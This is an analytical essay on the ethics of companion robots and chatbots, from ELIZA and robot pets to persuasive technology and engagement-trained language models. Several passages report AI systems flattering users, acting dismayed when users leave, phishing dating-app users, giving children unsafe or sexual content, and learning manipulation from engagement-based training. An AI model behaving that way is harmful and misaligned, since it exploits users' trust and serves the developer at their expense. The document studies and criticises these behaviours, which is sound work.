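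Lederberg's point about users who know they are talking to a machine carries over more easily. McCorduck describes a visit to Stanford by the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov, who asked to try Colby's program. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program asked about his family, and he told it his private worries about his wife and children while several people watched. Few people were less likely to mistake a program for a person. McCorduck felt she had seen two minds connect. The episode doesn't establish that, but it does show that someone can confide in a machine while knowing what it is.

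Defenders often compare this with fiction: people cry over characters in novels, and nobody thinks they are deluded. The comparison is partly fair, and a user who enjoys a companion chatbot as fiction has not been deceived. But unlike a novel, a chatbot adapts to its user and can go on for years, and people may act on its advice.

The other common defence is that people have always panicked about new media. Greist quotes a joke by Warner Slack, who programmed the first computer to interview a patient. In it, a sceptic watches a Sumerian carve the first words in stone, some 6,000 years ago, and predicts that people will soon stop talking to each other.

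The serious version now appears in debates about the law. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. By August 2026, US states had nearly 100 bills on chatbots. Ambrose thinks these bills come from the reflex to "protect the children" that follows every new technology, and that lawmakers are copying measures that did not work for social media. Ambrose opposes measures such as age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits and warning labels. Ambrose also argues that lawmakers should stop talking about addiction and should not "scapegoat sycophancy".

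Ambrose accepts that recent suicides of children, shootings and cases of radicalisation show "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". The main proposal is a flag that parents can set on a child's device to identify the user as a child to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would not collect more personal information. Ambrose also wants better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services.

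So Ambrose and the supporters of stricter laws disagree more about the remedy than about whether there is a problem. A plan that relies on parents is weak because the children who most need company may have the parents least likely to set the flag. The history of panics is a good reason to ask for evidence before passing a law, but it can't show that the present alarm is false, since some alarms about new products have been right.

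### What the defenders predicted

The defenders also made claims about the future. According to 99% Invisible, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer terminals for psychotherapy in cities. The table lists his idea with the other defenders' main expectations.

| Who | Year | What they expected | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colby and colleagues | 1966 | One system handles several hundred patients an hour, with therapists still involved | Clear, but only if the method works |
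| Sagan | 1975 | Therapy terminals across cities | Clear, and they never appeared |
| Lederberg | 1976 | Machines play some useful role in helping patients understand themselves | Very easy to satisfy |
| Selmi and colleagues | 1982 | Computers are unlikely to deliver therapy in its usual form, but may deliver packaged treatments for specific problems | Fairly clear |
| Greist | 2011 | Computer therapy adds to the care that clinicians give | Vague about how much |
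| Ambrose | 2026 | Differing state laws may burden companies and fail to protect children | Too early, and needs a measure of failure |

None of these predictions came with a deadline or a probability. McCarthy isn't in the table because his argument was conditional. He asked what would be wrong with a cure if there were one, but he did not predict one.

Most of the clinicians also assumed a professional would be involved. Colby and colleagues wanted therapists to run the system, and Selmi and colleagues expected technicians to monitor the treatment and therapists to take the harder cases. People can now confide in ChatGPT at home without a clinician. ChatGPT also offers the open-ended conversation that the builders of MORTON had given up on.

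## The case that simulated feeling deceives people and replaces human contact

Weizenbaum and Colby argued mainly about treatment, but the debate turned to companionship after shops began selling toy creatures that behaved as if they had feelings, in the late 1990s. Some researchers suggested that such machines could comfort lonely old people. Critics objected that people could get comfort from these machines only by believing something false about them, and that people would give a machine the time and attachment they would otherwise have given each other. Either objection could be right without the other. A care home might use robots that fool nobody to cut its nursing staff, and a widow might wrongly believe that her robot cat has feelings while seeing her family as often as before.

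### Sparrow's argument about robot dogs

*The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes the best-known case that robot pets deceive people. His main example was Sony's AIBO, which had sold about 90,000 units by then. It showed six "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes, and it passed through stages from "infant" to "adult". Its publicists insisted that it was not a toy and called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

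Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. A robot pet feels nothing. However well it imitates a dog, it is not pleased to see anyone.
2. Pets are good for people mostly because of the relationship, which needs a creature with experiences and needs of its own.
3. An owner who gets the same kind of comfort from a robot must therefore believe, at some level, that the robot returns the affection.
4. That belief is false, and people have a duty to themselves to see the world as it is. The duty is weak, but it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
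5. Companies do wrong if they make robots in order to produce such attachments, and may do wrong if they merely foresee them.

Sparrow blamed the robots' makers more than their owners, whom he considered foolish rather than unethical. He did not object to giving an aging relative a robot as a toy, comparable to a television or a spinning top. He accepted that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

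To show that happiness is not enough, Sparrow imagined connecting bedridden grandparents to a machine that convinced them they were going to dances and skiing. They would be delighted, but he thought few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it. The example is persuasive because the illusion replaces a whole life, which makes it less persuasive about a robot cat that sits on someone's lap for an hour.

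The argument is weakest where it infers a hidden belief from affection. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, an AIBO owner named Boutchia felt too guilty to sell her robot, Lila, to a buyer offering $850. Yet she said she knew "intellectually" that such robots had no feelings. Sparrow replied to owners like her that they must be mistaken subconsciously. But if every report of affection counts as evidence of a false belief, no owner could ever show that she wasn't deluded. Readers can also cry over a novel without secretly believing that its characters are real.

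Four years later Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, extended the argument to robots that might nurse, clean for or keep company with old people. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) puts less weight on the duty to see the world accurately and more on what people want. They argued that most of us want to have friends, not merely to believe that we have them. Someone who wanted a friend and got an imitation has not got what they wanted, however happy they feel. This is a better argument because it explains why the deception harms the person deceived, though it doesn't apply to someone who only wanted to be amused.

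The Sparrows also proposed a test. A representative group of older people would question roboticists, their critics and experts on care, and then vote on whether they wanted the robots. The organisers would have to offer realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours of human care or higher public spending, rather than a choice between a robot and nothing, which was close to the choice Colby had described in crowded hospitals. The Sparrows argued that society decides how much care to pay for, and so decides whether people have an alternative to robots. They expected older people to reject most of the robots, although they acknowledged that residents in one nursing-home trial had liked theirs.

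### Counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about a more basic deception, over whether a person is there at all. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he called programs that can pass for human online "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his description of them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Dennett feared that they would make people distrust one another, just as forged banknotes make people distrust real ones. He wanted the law to ban making counterfeit people and passing them on.

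In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, published on Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that Dennett's unease came partly from DigiDan, a language model that other philosophers had trained on Dennett's writings. When they showed experts on his work one real answer and four from the model, the experts picked the real one only about half the time.

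Dennett's complaint is easier to remedy than Sparrow's. If someone on a dating site mistakes a program for a person, disclosure would correct the mistake. Boutchia already knew that Lila was a program, and knowing it did not change how she felt.

Dennett's own philosophy makes the word "counterfeit" awkward. He had long argued that something has beliefs if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as having them. By that standard a good chatbot has beliefs of some kind. He could reply that a person not only has beliefs but can also make a promise and suffer for breaking it.

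### When pretending counts as deception

Danaher thinks critics have treated different kinds of deception as one. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he distinguished lies about the outside world, false signs of feeling, and hidden abilities. A robot might report the wrong weather, whimper when someone drops it, or close its "eyes" while its camera keeps recording. Danaher considered the hidden recording the most serious, because it betrays the owner's trust. He doubted that the whimper was deception. He argued that we judge other people's feelings by how they behave, so a robot that consistently behaved like a friend would give us the same grounds for calling it one.

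But we judge whether others have feelings by more than their behaviour. We also know that other people have bodies and histories like our own, and that a robot whimpers because a designer wanted it to. This gives us a reason to discount the robot's whimper, which we rarely have when a child whimpers.

Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, objected in *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012) that critics hold robots to a standard of sincerity that people often fail to meet. A tired nurse's smile, for example, is partly an act. He later compared robots to stage magic, in which the audience helps maintain the illusion, and argued that we should ask who puts on the show and why. This comparison fits Boutchia better than Sparrow's account does. It fits the nurse less well, because a nurse who puts on a smile would usually still be sorry if the patient died.

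Children complicate the idea of willing pretence. Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, among the sharpest critics of care robots, saw nothing wrong with a puppet show, even if very young children believe in the puppets. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, they argued that such an illusion became harmful deceit when someone used it to draw a child into a false relationship, or when it led parents to overestimate the machine. They therefore judged a deception by its purpose and results, which seems right, because a robot that is harmless at a funfair could do damage in a nursery.

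Chatbots weaken the defence in one respect, because they use words. Turkle, who had studied people's relationships with machines since the 1970s, takes the strongest position. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". This is too sweeping, since few people who read "I can't find that file" imagine a self behind it. But when a chatbot says "I was thinking about you last night", the sentence is false about what happened as well as about feelings, because the chatbot's model normally runs only when it has something to respond to. By Danaher's own classification, that is closer to the false weather report than to the whimper.

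### What children told Turkle

In her early fieldwork, Turkle studied whether children thought machines were alive. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that young children decide this by looking at how a thing moves. In the late 1970s, Turkle watched children with the first electronic toys, such as the talking spelling game Speak & Spell, and published her findings in *The Second Self* (1984). Turkle (2004) recalls that the children argued about the machine's psychology rather than its movement. They asked whether it knew things on its own, whether it cheated and whether it knew it was cheating.

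Turkle reported in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000) that children called Furbies "sort of alive" because they felt attached to the toys and imagined that the Furby might be attached in return. According to MIT News, she quoted a six-year-old at a lecture who said that his Furby was "alive for a Furby" and should have arms because it might want to hug him.

Turkle thought these toys differed from dolls because they seem to have minds of their own. Children have always treated dolls as nearly alive, but a child has to invent what a doll feels. In Black Science Fiction Society's *Programmed for Love*, Turkle says that eye contact or a simple sign of recognition is enough to make us respond to a programmed toy as a fellow creature.

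Turkle and her colleagues also introduced 60 children aged five to thirteen to Cog and Kismet, two robots at MIT. The Sharkeys report that when Kismet failed to speak, the children said it was deaf, ill, shy or too young to understand. They held to their view of the robots even after the researchers had shown them how the machines worked. MetaFilter's *But, but, is not Johnny 5 alive?* (2011) recounts a case from Turkle's book *Alone Together* (2011) in which a 12-year-old, Estelle, decided during a malfunction that Kismet didn't like her. She withdrew and filled up on snacks, and the team held an emergency meeting about the ethics of exposing a child to a robot that seemed uninterested in her.

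Other children worried Turkle because they did not care whether something was alive. She asked some who were looking at a Galápagos turtle whether a museum should tell visitors if it used a robot instead, and several said there was no real need. In the same 2006 London Review of Books article, she described a nursing-home resident sitting with Paro, the robot seal, after her son had broken off contact with her. Turkle later wrote of a "robotic moment". Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship* explains that she meant people's readiness to accept such machines, whatever the machines could do.

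Her interviews are good evidence that children form attachments to robots, but they don't show clearly what the children believed. In an experiment that the Sharkeys describe, Kahn and colleagues gave preschool children an AIBO and a stuffed dog. About two thirds said that the AIBO had mental states, and the answers about the stuffed dog were very similar. So when small children say that a robot has mental states, they may just be talking about it as they talk about other toys. Their behaviour differed more, with 184 cases of children mistreating the stuffed dog and only 39 with the AIBO. The Sharkeys conclude that the children treated the robot more like a living creature, but the children may also have been wary of an object that moved by itself.

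### Companionship without demands

Turkle's main warning is that people who get used to such company will come to prefer machines to people. Friends have needs of their own, and they can be bored, hurt or unavailable. People learn to deal with this through practice, much of it uncomfortable. If a machine gives them the feeling of friendship without the discomfort, they practise less and find other people harder to deal with. In a 2017 passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Why these friendly robots can't be good friends to our kids* (2017), Turkle added that these machines "may get in the way" of children developing empathy.

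This describes chatbots better than it describes the toys she began with. Children became attached to Tamagotchis partly because the toys constantly demanded attention. The Sparrows had argued that a robot pet its owner can switch off is convenient but hard to take seriously as a companion, while one that insists on attention loses its advantage over a real dog. They thought designers might never find a workable compromise. Chatbots came close to one by holding people's interest through conversation, and most can be left unused for weeks without demanding attention.

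Turkle thinks people were ready for this before chatbots arrived. She told Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) that the most common remark in her research is "I'd rather text than talk", and that people prefer texting because they feel less vulnerable. She blames living through screens for getting us used to treating programs as people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023). In a radio interview summarized by MIT News, she said relationships with chatbots can be beneficial but worried that they create unrealistic expectations of people. The publisher's description of her 2026 book, Hachette Book Group's *Artificial Intimacy*, goes further and blames technology for the most "alienated, depressed, and lonely" generation ever.

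Turkle's observations do not show that undemanding company weakens people's capacity for friendship. Showing that would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who did not use the machines. Otherwise it is hard to know whether the machine use or the difficulty with friendship came first, since people who find others difficult have more reason to choose a machine. One could also object that pets ask for little conversation or compromise, and few people think owning a hamster makes a child worse at friendship. Turkle's best reply is that people do not mistake a pet for a confidant. Studies of lonely chatbot users test her claim more directly than any of the earlier work on robots.

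In After Babel's *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes giving a talk at a class reunion, where many of her classmates were ill or had lost partners. She demonstrated ChatGPT by telling it about her stress, and its sympathetic reply surprised even her. She then argued that chatbots cannot know or hear us. In the following days, her classmates asked her to help them install ChatGPT. Turkle took this as a sign that they weren't engaging with her concerns, but they may have heard the warning and decided that they wanted the chatbot anyway.

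### The robot nannies

The Sharkeys warned more specifically about small children. In 2010, companies in Japan and South Korea were already selling or developing childcare robots. One of them, PaPeRo, could send pictures of a child to a parent's phone, and it told jokes or danced when it had trouble with a conversation. The Sharkeys thought that in the next 5 to 15 years robots might be able to keep children safe and meet their physical needs for as long as parents wanted, though they stressed that nobody could predict the timing precisely.

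The Sharkeys feared that robot carers would harm attachment, the bond between a young child and its main carer. Children form a secure attachment when the carer notices what they need and responds appropriately. A robot might recognise a crying face and produce a soothing noise, but a good carer works out whether the child is hungry, has lost a toy or heard its parents arguing the night before. The Sharkeys argued that children bond easily and so would bond with the robot anyway, but that children raised mostly by a robot would at best be insecurely attached and might develop a serious disorder.

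No one could ethically test near-exclusive robot care on children, so the Sharkeys relied on indirect evidence. They drew on studies of neglected children and on Harry Harlow's experiments from the 1950s, in which baby monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy "mother" for comfort but still grew up disturbed. This evidence makes a strong case against such care, but it has little bearing on an hour a day with a robot, which the Sharkeys thought was probably no worse than television.

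The journal *Interaction Studies* published the Sharkeys' article with replies from other researchers. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse thought it was too early to worry. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with many of the Sharkeys' points but thought they had exaggerated the danger. In her reply, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, she predicted that companies would avoid liability by selling the robots as toys or monitors, with disclaimers on the box, and that parents would use them much as they use television. She worried instead that some children would come to prefer machines because machines are more predictable than people. Zoll and Spielhagen were more alarmed than the Sharkeys. They argued that even part-time care could affect attachment, because a robot, unlike a television, encourages children to form a relationship with it.

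In their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explained that they had deliberately chosen the extreme case, as engineers test a system to breaking point. They conceded that the robots were more likely to arrive by stealth than through open advertising. On this view, taken partly from the philosopher Blay Whitby, parents would start with good intentions and strict limits, but long working hours would gradually weaken those limits.

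### What became of the machines

By 2025, the end of the Sharkeys' 15 years, no robot could bring up a toddler. Robots have not replaced nurses either. The Sparrows doubted that robots would soon be able to lift, wash or fetch things for old people, but they expected care homes to cut staff if such robots did work. The best evidence comes from Japan, which subsidised care robots heavily. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) found that nursing homes with robots there employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts. Most of these robots monitored residents or helped to lift them, so the finding is weaker evidence about companion robots.

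Robots could still reduce human contact in a way the Sparrows had not emphasised. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try out a lifting robot, the humanoid robot Pepper and Paro. Staff had to move, clean, set up and supervise the machines, which left them less time to talk to residents, and they soon stopped using them. This was one home, but it suggests that robots can reduce human contact by giving staff more work, as well as by taking over work that staff used to do.

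A large trial of Paro also bears on Sparrow's argument. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some had sessions with Paro, some had sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest received their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation somewhat compared with usual care, but it did better than the switched-off version only at holding people's attention. Much of the comfort seems to have come from having something soft to hold. That doesn't require believing that it returns one's affection, although some residents may have mistaken either version for a real animal.

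Companion robots for the home mostly failed as businesses. Jibo, a talking robot for families, lost its servers in 2019. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding deal fell through. It made Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children aged five to ten about their feelings. Moxie depended on the company's servers and might soon stop talking. Parents had to explain this to their children, and Embodied sent them a letter to help. The company later released software to let owners keep their robots running. A six-year-old's distress at losing a robot is real, even if grief for a robot might be mere sentimentality, as Sparrow had suggested.

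Talking toys have since returned in a cheaper form that uses a language model for conversation. As Bryson roughly predicted, companies sell them as toys and parents decide how long to leave a child with them. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported on tests of several. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail, and its maker temporarily withdrew it. Some toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. The Sharkeys had written much more about what a machine would fail to give a child than about what it might say.

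Their point about inappropriate responses has held up better. In 2026 researchers at the University of Cambridge reported on a small group of young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that talks using a language model. The toy was poor at pretend play and often misread the children's feelings. When one child said "I'm sad", it told the child not to worry and cheerfully suggested that they keep having fun.

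## The case that machines people trust will be used to exploit them

Sparrow's objection to robot pets would apply even if a charity gave them away. Other critics worried less about whether a machine's affection was false than about who controlled the machine. If people trust a robot or chatbot, the company behind it can use that trust to sell them things, learn their secrets or change their opinions. This warning goes back to the 1990s, when a researcher who wanted computers to persuade people was one of the first to discuss it at length.

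### Fogg's persuasive computers

B. J. Fogg of Stanford University called his subject "captology", from the first letters of "computers as persuasive technologies". In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) counted something as persuasion only if somebody intended it. A storm that makes people buy umbrellas isn't persuading them. Machines have no intentions either, so in his view a persuasive program gets its purpose from people: its designers, someone who gives it to another person, or users who want to change their own habits. These purposes can conflict in a companion chatbot, because the user may want to feel less lonely while the company wants the user to keep paying.

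Most of Fogg's examples were benign, such as a CD-ROM character that praised children for eating fruit and vegetables. He also listed some that troubled him, including a slot machine whose animation and narration made gambling more absorbing, and software that seemed to require registration and then dialled the company to pass on personal information. In most of the troubling cases, he wrote, companies stood to gain profit or information while individuals stood to lose money, privacy or freedom.

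In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), Fogg gave computers six advantages over human persuaders:

- They are persistent, and can repeat a request without getting tired or embarrassed.
- They allow anonymity, which helps when people are ashamed to raise a subject with another person.
- They can store and use huge volumes of data.
- They can combine many modalities, such as text, sound and video.
- Their software can scale, so a technique that works on one person can soon reach millions.
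- They can be ubiquitous, including in places where a salesman would be unwelcome.

Present chatbots have all six. Fogg counted interactivity as an advantage over older media but not over people, who were then far better at conversation. But he already knew that computers could flatter. In 1997 he and his colleague Clifford Nass had published a paper about it, "Silicon Sycophants", and MIT Technology Review (2010) describes one of his experiments, in which people were willing to do more work if the computer gave them flattering feedback.

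The book's chapter on ethics names six concerns particular to persuasive technology. Its novelty can hide the intention to persuade, and people may trust it because computers have a good reputation. It can keep trying to persuade them, and it controls which responses they can give. It can affect emotions but "can't be affected by them", and it can't take responsibility for the result.

Fogg considered some methods always unethical and thought others, including surveillance and conditioning (rewarding a behaviour so that people repeat it), should raise a red flag. He also proposed a seven-step check in which designers list everyone with a stake in the product and what each could gain or lose, work out who gains and loses most, judge the result by their values, and acknowledge the assumptions they started with. In 1998 he had asked designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal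 freedom.

The check may reveal someone who loses out whom nobody had considered, but designers who carry it out themselves are judging their own product. Fogg wanted researchers to act as watchdogs, although he thought the best remedy was to educate people about persuasion. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* reports a criticism from Knowles, a researcher who had worked on encouraging people to spend money locally. Knowles thinks the field has failed to examine whether its techniques manipulate people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

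According to Fogg's account on LittleSis, a website about powerful people and their connections, his lab made a video in 2006 to alert the US Federal Trade Commission to problems with persuasive technology. He drew particular attention to the political use of "persuasion profiles", which record the kinds of appeal that work on each person.

### Eight principles for designers

*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) set out eight principles for designers. The motive and the intended outcome must both be ones that would be ethical if the persuasion were done without the technology. Designers are responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. They must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and they must look closely at any product that passes personal information to a third party. They should disclose their motives, methods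 and intended outcomes. The product must not misinform people. Designers should never try to persuade people of anything that they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of.

The principle on disclosure has a large exception for cases in which disclosure would significantly undermine "an otherwise ethical goal". A company that believes its chatbot is good for lonely people could use that exception to justify hiding how the chatbot keeps them talking. The last principle is also weaker than it looks, because a designer who enjoys gambling might consent to a more absorbing slot machine.

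Every year Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander asked students for "dark side" designs. One was My Secret Pal, a toy that tells a child its secrets. The child naturally tells some in return, and the parents can search the recording to learn how to take better care of the child. Two decades later, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) worried that companies could listen to similar exchanges. A child who thinks of an internet-connected doll such as Hello Barbie as a friend may confide in it without knowing that someone could use those secrets to influence what the child buys.

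Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also asked whether financial software that secretly pushed certain companies' shares would be any worse than a stockbroker who earns a bonus for doing so. They thought the motives were much the same. But people expect some dishonesty from a salesperson and watch for signs of it, whereas they don't expect it from a machine and have no instinct for detecting it.

### Scheutz's one-sided bonds

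The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz shifted the argument from persuasion to affection in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2011), starting from the fact that people become attached even to very simple robots. Sharkey and Sharkey cite several studies in which this happened, including adults who became attached to robot vacuum cleaners and toddlers at a day-care centre who bonded with a robot over five months.

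These bonds are one-sided. According to Scheutz, human emotional responses evolved among creatures that return them. Guilt or empathy would normally hold back someone who wanted to take advantage of a friend, but a robot has neither.

Knowing that a robot isn't alive may not protect its owner from exploitation. That knowledge didn't stop Boutchia from feeling guilty about selling her AIBO. People have also become attached to remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, even though an operator who steers one by hand can hardly believe it is alive.

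Whoever controls the robot can then exploit its owner's bond with it. In an early abstract, Scheutz imagined a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it recommend products to its owner. In the 2011 chapter, as Sharkey and Sharkey summarise it, a company does this instead, which is more worrying because a company doesn't need to break in.

Other writers have imagined cruder methods. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) asks what would happen if a robot that claims to love its owner also took small payments, or asked the owner to buy it brothers and sisters. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) pictures robots that withhold affection until the owner buys something else, and suggests keeping social robots away from tasks that involve money.

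People can be fond of a machine, such as a vacuum cleaner, without being persuaded by it, so the argument also needs evidence that fondness makes people easier to persuade. Some indirect evidence comes from *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which cites research in which one-sided attachments, of the kind people form to celebrities and fictional characters, increased the intention to buy and encouraged impulse purchases. In the field study *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (2022), the robot at the entrance failed to bring in passers-by and the number of customers stayed the same, but customers bought more goods or more expensive ones while the robots were working. These customers had no bond with the robots, so the study shows that a robot can help to sell bread, but not whether affection would increase the effect.

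Scheutz also made a much stronger claim, that social robots might "possibly completely destroy human societies". The example of the household robot doesn't support that claim. He proposed giving robots something like feelings of their own, which might make the bond less one-sided but wouldn't stop a company from overriding those feelings.

He underestimated how widely his argument would apply. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, an earlier paper he wrote with a colleague, treated autonomy and a physical body as two critical properties that make people see robots differently from computers. But people also become attached to companion chatbots, which have no body.

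### The same warning about language models

By 2015 criminals were using conversational machines to exploit people. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) mentions programs on the dating app Tinder that posed as people and tried to get users to download other apps or reveal their credit card details. Telling users that they were talking to a program would have ruined that trick, but it would do less against a company whose customers already know this. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog's question "whom does the robot serve", quoted in Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, is a better one to ask in that case.

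The fullest attempt to answer it for language models is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind. It covers programs that converse with users and carry out tasks for them. Lists of language-model risks from 2021 had mentioned manipulation more briefly. Gabriel and colleagues considered four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their account, an assistant can go wrong by favouring the developer at the user's expense.

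The 2024 report also distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it will act in the user's interest. Good answers about tax are evidence of competence but not of loyalty, and a friendly, human-like manner encourages people to assume both. Weizenbaum described a similar mistake in 1966, when he worried that a program's apparent understanding would make people trust its judgement. The report also considers developers' commercial interests, and warns developers not to exploit users' emotional dependence or encourage users to rely on a product unless they are properly committed to those users' needs.

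*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes how this might work. A celebrity records one advertisement for everybody, but a virtual partner can fit the message to a single listener. When a user asks what to have for dinner, the partner could name a restaurant that has paid for the mention. It could influence the user in the same way when asked who won a political debate. Such influence is harder to spot in a chatbot because most chatbots give a single answer, whereas a search engine lists several sources. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user doesn't see the alternatives the chatbot leaves out.

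A company can also profit from attachment without persuading anyone. Sony's newer AIBO robot dog needs a subscription, and Literary Hub's *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* asks whether the subscription price will reflect the cost of the servers or how much owners love their dogs.

### How a system could become manipulative

Fogg and Scheutz mostly imagined that someone would choose the tactics, but a language model can pick them up in training without anyone choosing them. Suppose a company earns more when people use its chatbot for longer. It measures how long they talk, whether they come back and which replies they like, then trains the chatbot on those signals, as developers already do with human approval. If flattery, personal questions or a show of sadness at goodbye keep people talking, such replies score well and become more common, and the staff may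 see only that these measures have improved.

Companies have already used part of this process. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues describe how Chai Research trained a program to score replies, using signs of whether users had found earlier replies engaging. The chatbot produced several replies and sent one with a high score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. But people also talk longer to someone interesting, so longer conversations aren't evidence of manipulation by themselves.

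*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberate manipulation, such as tuning a model to maximise screen time, from manipulation that arises as a by-product of training. The distinction matters when assigning blame but makes little difference to the user. Critics have described this by-product so often that, under Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule about predictable outcomes, a company could no longer claim it didn't foresee it.

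The strength of the incentive depends on how the company makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more from every extra minute of use. One that charges a flat monthly fee earns more when customers renew, and may even lose money on a subscriber who talks all day, since each reply uses computing power. It therefore has less reason to prolong conversations, but still has a strong reason to make cancelling feel like a loss. Chat services have started to carry advertisements too, and Shi and colleagues mention one trial that placed "sponsored follow-up questions" inside the conversation.

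### Reasons to doubt the warning

Companies that exploit their users may lose them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was absurdly flattering. The company said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode supports both sides, because training on approval helped produce the fault critics had predicted, and OpenAI quickly fixed it out of embarrassment. But users noticed the flattery because it was so crude. Competition is also weaker when people are attached, because leaving a companion chatbot means losing the companion, while someone who distrusts a search engine can switch to another in seconds.

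People may also be harder to persuade than critics assume. Customers often suspect a catch when an offer is too generous, and *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) applies this idea to a robot that sells cars. Even buyers who don't think the robot is greedy can suspect that the dealership programmed it for its own benefit. If people routinely reason like this, they are already asking Hartzog's question.

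Shi and colleagues found gaps in this defence. They showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral in each pair. Participants readily noticed commercial bias and intrusions on privacy, and most resisted what they saw as deceptive. They often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness, and a smaller group accepted or even preferred manipulative replies that they found comforting or entertaining. The study is small, and participants judged written scenarios rather than a chatbot they knew well. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier research on websites, in which subtle tricks more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. This suggests that suspicion protects people mainly against clumsy manipulation.

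Human sellers have always used charm, flattery and false friendship. Scheutz compares a robot without a conscience to a friend who has one, when the proper comparison is with a salesperson on commission. *Knowledge Isn't Power* grants that people pose the same risk, but replies that they don't expect social manipulation from a machine and have little practice in dealing with it. Machines should lose that advantage as people become familiar with talking to them. Fogg's points about scale and data will last longer, because no salesperson can remember a million customers' troubles and talk to all of them every night. Machines are easier to check, though, because an inspector can test the same software that everyone uses but can't test a million separate salespeople.

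### What each side should expect to see

None of the critics gave a date or a probability. The table shows what their arguments imply and the opposite expectation of people who trust competition. Only part of the table comes from written predictions.

| Who | What we should see if they are right | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Fogg | Persuasive technology spreads well beyond shopping, and campaigns use profiles of what sways each person | Tailored appeals work no better than ordinary ones |
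| Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander | Products that break the principles cause harm that their designers could have predicted | The harms come mostly from products that followed the principles |
| Scheutz | Attached owners follow a machine's recommendations more than other users do, even when they know it feels nothing | Attachment makes no difference to what people buy |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Users trust assistants to act in their interest when the developer's interest differs | Users adjust their trust once they know who profits |
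| Critics of training on engagement | Systems trained to prolong use flatter more and make leaving harder, without anyone planning it | Longer use comes only from better answers |
| Those who trust competition | Companies that exploit users lose them to more honest rivals | Exploitative products keep their users for years |

Outsiders can check some of this by running experiments with volunteers, but the best evidence on engagement comes from comparing two versions of a chatbot on thousands of real customers. Companies do this routinely but rarely publish the results, and they have little reason to measure whether customers who stayed longer were better off.

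## Does knowing that it is a machine protect people?

Critics and defenders of conversational machines disagree about how much users are protected by knowing that they are talking to a machine. Lederberg saw less to worry about if ELIZA's users knew this, whereas Scheutz thought a company could exploit even an owner who knew that a robot felt nothing. If this knowledge protects people, a clear label is most of what they need; otherwise, companies have to change how the machines behave.

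The argument often gets muddled because being "taken in" by a machine can mean three different things:

- **Mistaken identity.** The user believes that a person is replying. The salesman who lost his temper with ELIZA made this mistake, as did some users of Zo.
- **Belief in feelings.** The user knows it is a machine but believes that it cares or suffers, as some children believed of their Furbies.
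- **Social response.** The user believes neither of these things and still treats the machine somewhat like a person. Boutchia's guilt about selling her robot dog is an example.

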